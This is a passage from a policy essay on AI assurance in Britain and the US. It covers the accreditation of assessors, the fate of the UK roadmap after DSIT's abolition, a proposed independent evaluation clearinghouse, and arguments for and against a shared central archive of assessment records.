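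Even then, a link between ratings and incidents wouldn't prove that assurance prevents harm, because well-run organisations may earn better ratings and also have fewer incidents for other reasons. Researchers could test this better by randomly choosing which willing organisations get a full assessment this year and which wait until next year.

### Who would keep the records and check the assessors

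Britain has the more developed plan for the assessors. The UK government's roadmap of September 2025 valued the country's AI assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024 and suggested it could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the accountants' professional body, sets out the options that the government considered for checking quality:

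| Model | What earns the mark | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | An individual assessor | Needs courses and qualifications that mostly don't exist yet |
| Process certification | One method, such as a bias audit | Expensive for small firms, and the standard may date quickly |
| Accreditation | The assurance firm | Few technical standards to judge firms against |

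The government chose to start by professionalising the people who carry out AI assurance. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) explains that professionalising a field usually means training or certification, and can also mean codes of conduct, membership bodies and standard practices. Wiggin (2025) reports that the government thought the market was too new for general requirements for certifying organisations. UKAS, the national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. That standard covers how an organisation manages its AI, so a certified supplier could still sell a tool that leaves out falls.

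The government has since abolished the department behind the roadmap, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026) reported this as likely on 20 July 2026, the day Andy Burnham became prime minister, and the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), confirmed it two days later. AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, but the fact sheet doesn't mention AI assurance. The Institute for Government, a think tank, complained that the minister for AI now has responsibilities in two departments, neither of which hosts the government's digital service.

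The roadmap is still online, with a notice that the previous government published it, and work on it has continued. BCS launched the stakeholder consortium in the week of the reshuffle. According to Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, BCS was still waiting to hear where in government the consortium would sit. By late November, Buckley described delivery of the roadmap as well under way. Buckley works for techUK, the technology trade association, which leads the consortium's industry group and therefore has an interest in reporting progress.

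The funding seems to have moved more slowly. ICAEW reported that an £11 million fund for new assurance methods would take its first applications in spring 2026. techUK's *One year on* (2026), the notice for a conference in late September, still referred to the fund "as it opens for applications". The National Physical Laboratory's new Centre for AI Measurement is supposed to make assurance claims easier to compare.

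The consortium's founding members include BCS, UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, but no local authority. Besides the code of ethics, the skills framework and the map of information that assessors need, it is due to make recommendations in its first year on data standards, working with other countries' rules and building the profession.

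All of these would help, but none would create an archive. Even if the consortium delivers everything on time, Britain will have better-trained assessors whose results are still stored separately. The data standards group could do the most to fix this by recommending a common record and common identifiers, which would cost much less than certifying people.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a US federal body to oversee the firms that audit AI models. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits, funded by fees from companies that opt in. Companies have a real conflict of interest when they test their own models or choose their assessors. The proposal overstates the problem by saying that safety claims now rely entirely on these evaluations, since government institutes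 also test models.

Neutral assignment would also make auditors' pass rates comparable, which matters more for a cumulative record. Suppose one auditor passes 90% of the systems it sees and another passes 70%. If companies choose their auditors, the first may be lenient or may have better clients. If the clearinghouse assigns 100 systems to each at random, a gap of 20 points is 3.7 standard errors, and leniency becomes the likely explanation. The clearinghouse could also send a few systems to two auditors without telling either, which would finally measure how far professional teams agree on a whole assessment.

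Despite the name, the proposal's four main recommendations are about accrediting, funding, overseeing and assigning auditors. A clearinghouse that did all of this while keeping each report confidential would produce trustworthy verdicts but little shared knowledge.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, supports outside assessment in principle but warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than people, overlook the most important ways that risks arise, or neglect the harms that affect people most. These warnings imply that any assessment body must examine the system where the harm would occur, choose its questions with the people affected in mind, and be able to publish findings that a company dislikes. Accrediting assessors won't solve two further problems described in the Center's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026):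 it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want them to, and experts don't agree on which risks matter most.

### The case against a central body

Government priorities and institutions change. DSIT lasted less than a year after it published its roadmap, and the Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. It proposes that private auditors do the testing while the government oversees them from a distance. This protects individual audits better than it protects the clearinghouse, since a hostile administration could still change the standards or appoint allies. The records would be safer if universities, audit offices and standards bodies each held a full copy, because no minister could then close the archive.

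Another worry is that a central body will fix the rules too early. One of the government's doubts about process certification was that standards might be too static. That is a good argument against national pass marks but a weak one against a common record, because a date, a version number and a count of cases will still be useful when today's tests are obsolete, and the format's maintainers can add fields without changing old entries.

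Small firms fear the expense, with some reason. ICAEW reports that the government compared process certification with the scheme for cyber-security products, where time and cost had kept many firms out. An archive need not keep firms out if depositing a record is free and only accreditation carries a fee.

Sector regulators may also know more than any central office. Buckley wants them to lead on AI in essential services, and a water engineer probably shouldn't be assessing care notes. But regulators can keep their own records and still let people search them together. Clinical trials already have many national registers and a World Health Organization portal that searches across them. The list of identifiers does have to be central, though, because a search could miss records that use a different name for the same tool.

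The last objection is that the body would have a conflict of interest. An organisation that accredits auditors looks bad when their assessments turn out to be wrong, so it has a motive to keep quiet about errors. The simplest answer is to have one organisation decide who may assess, and another keep the records and publish how the assessors' verdicts compared with what happened later.
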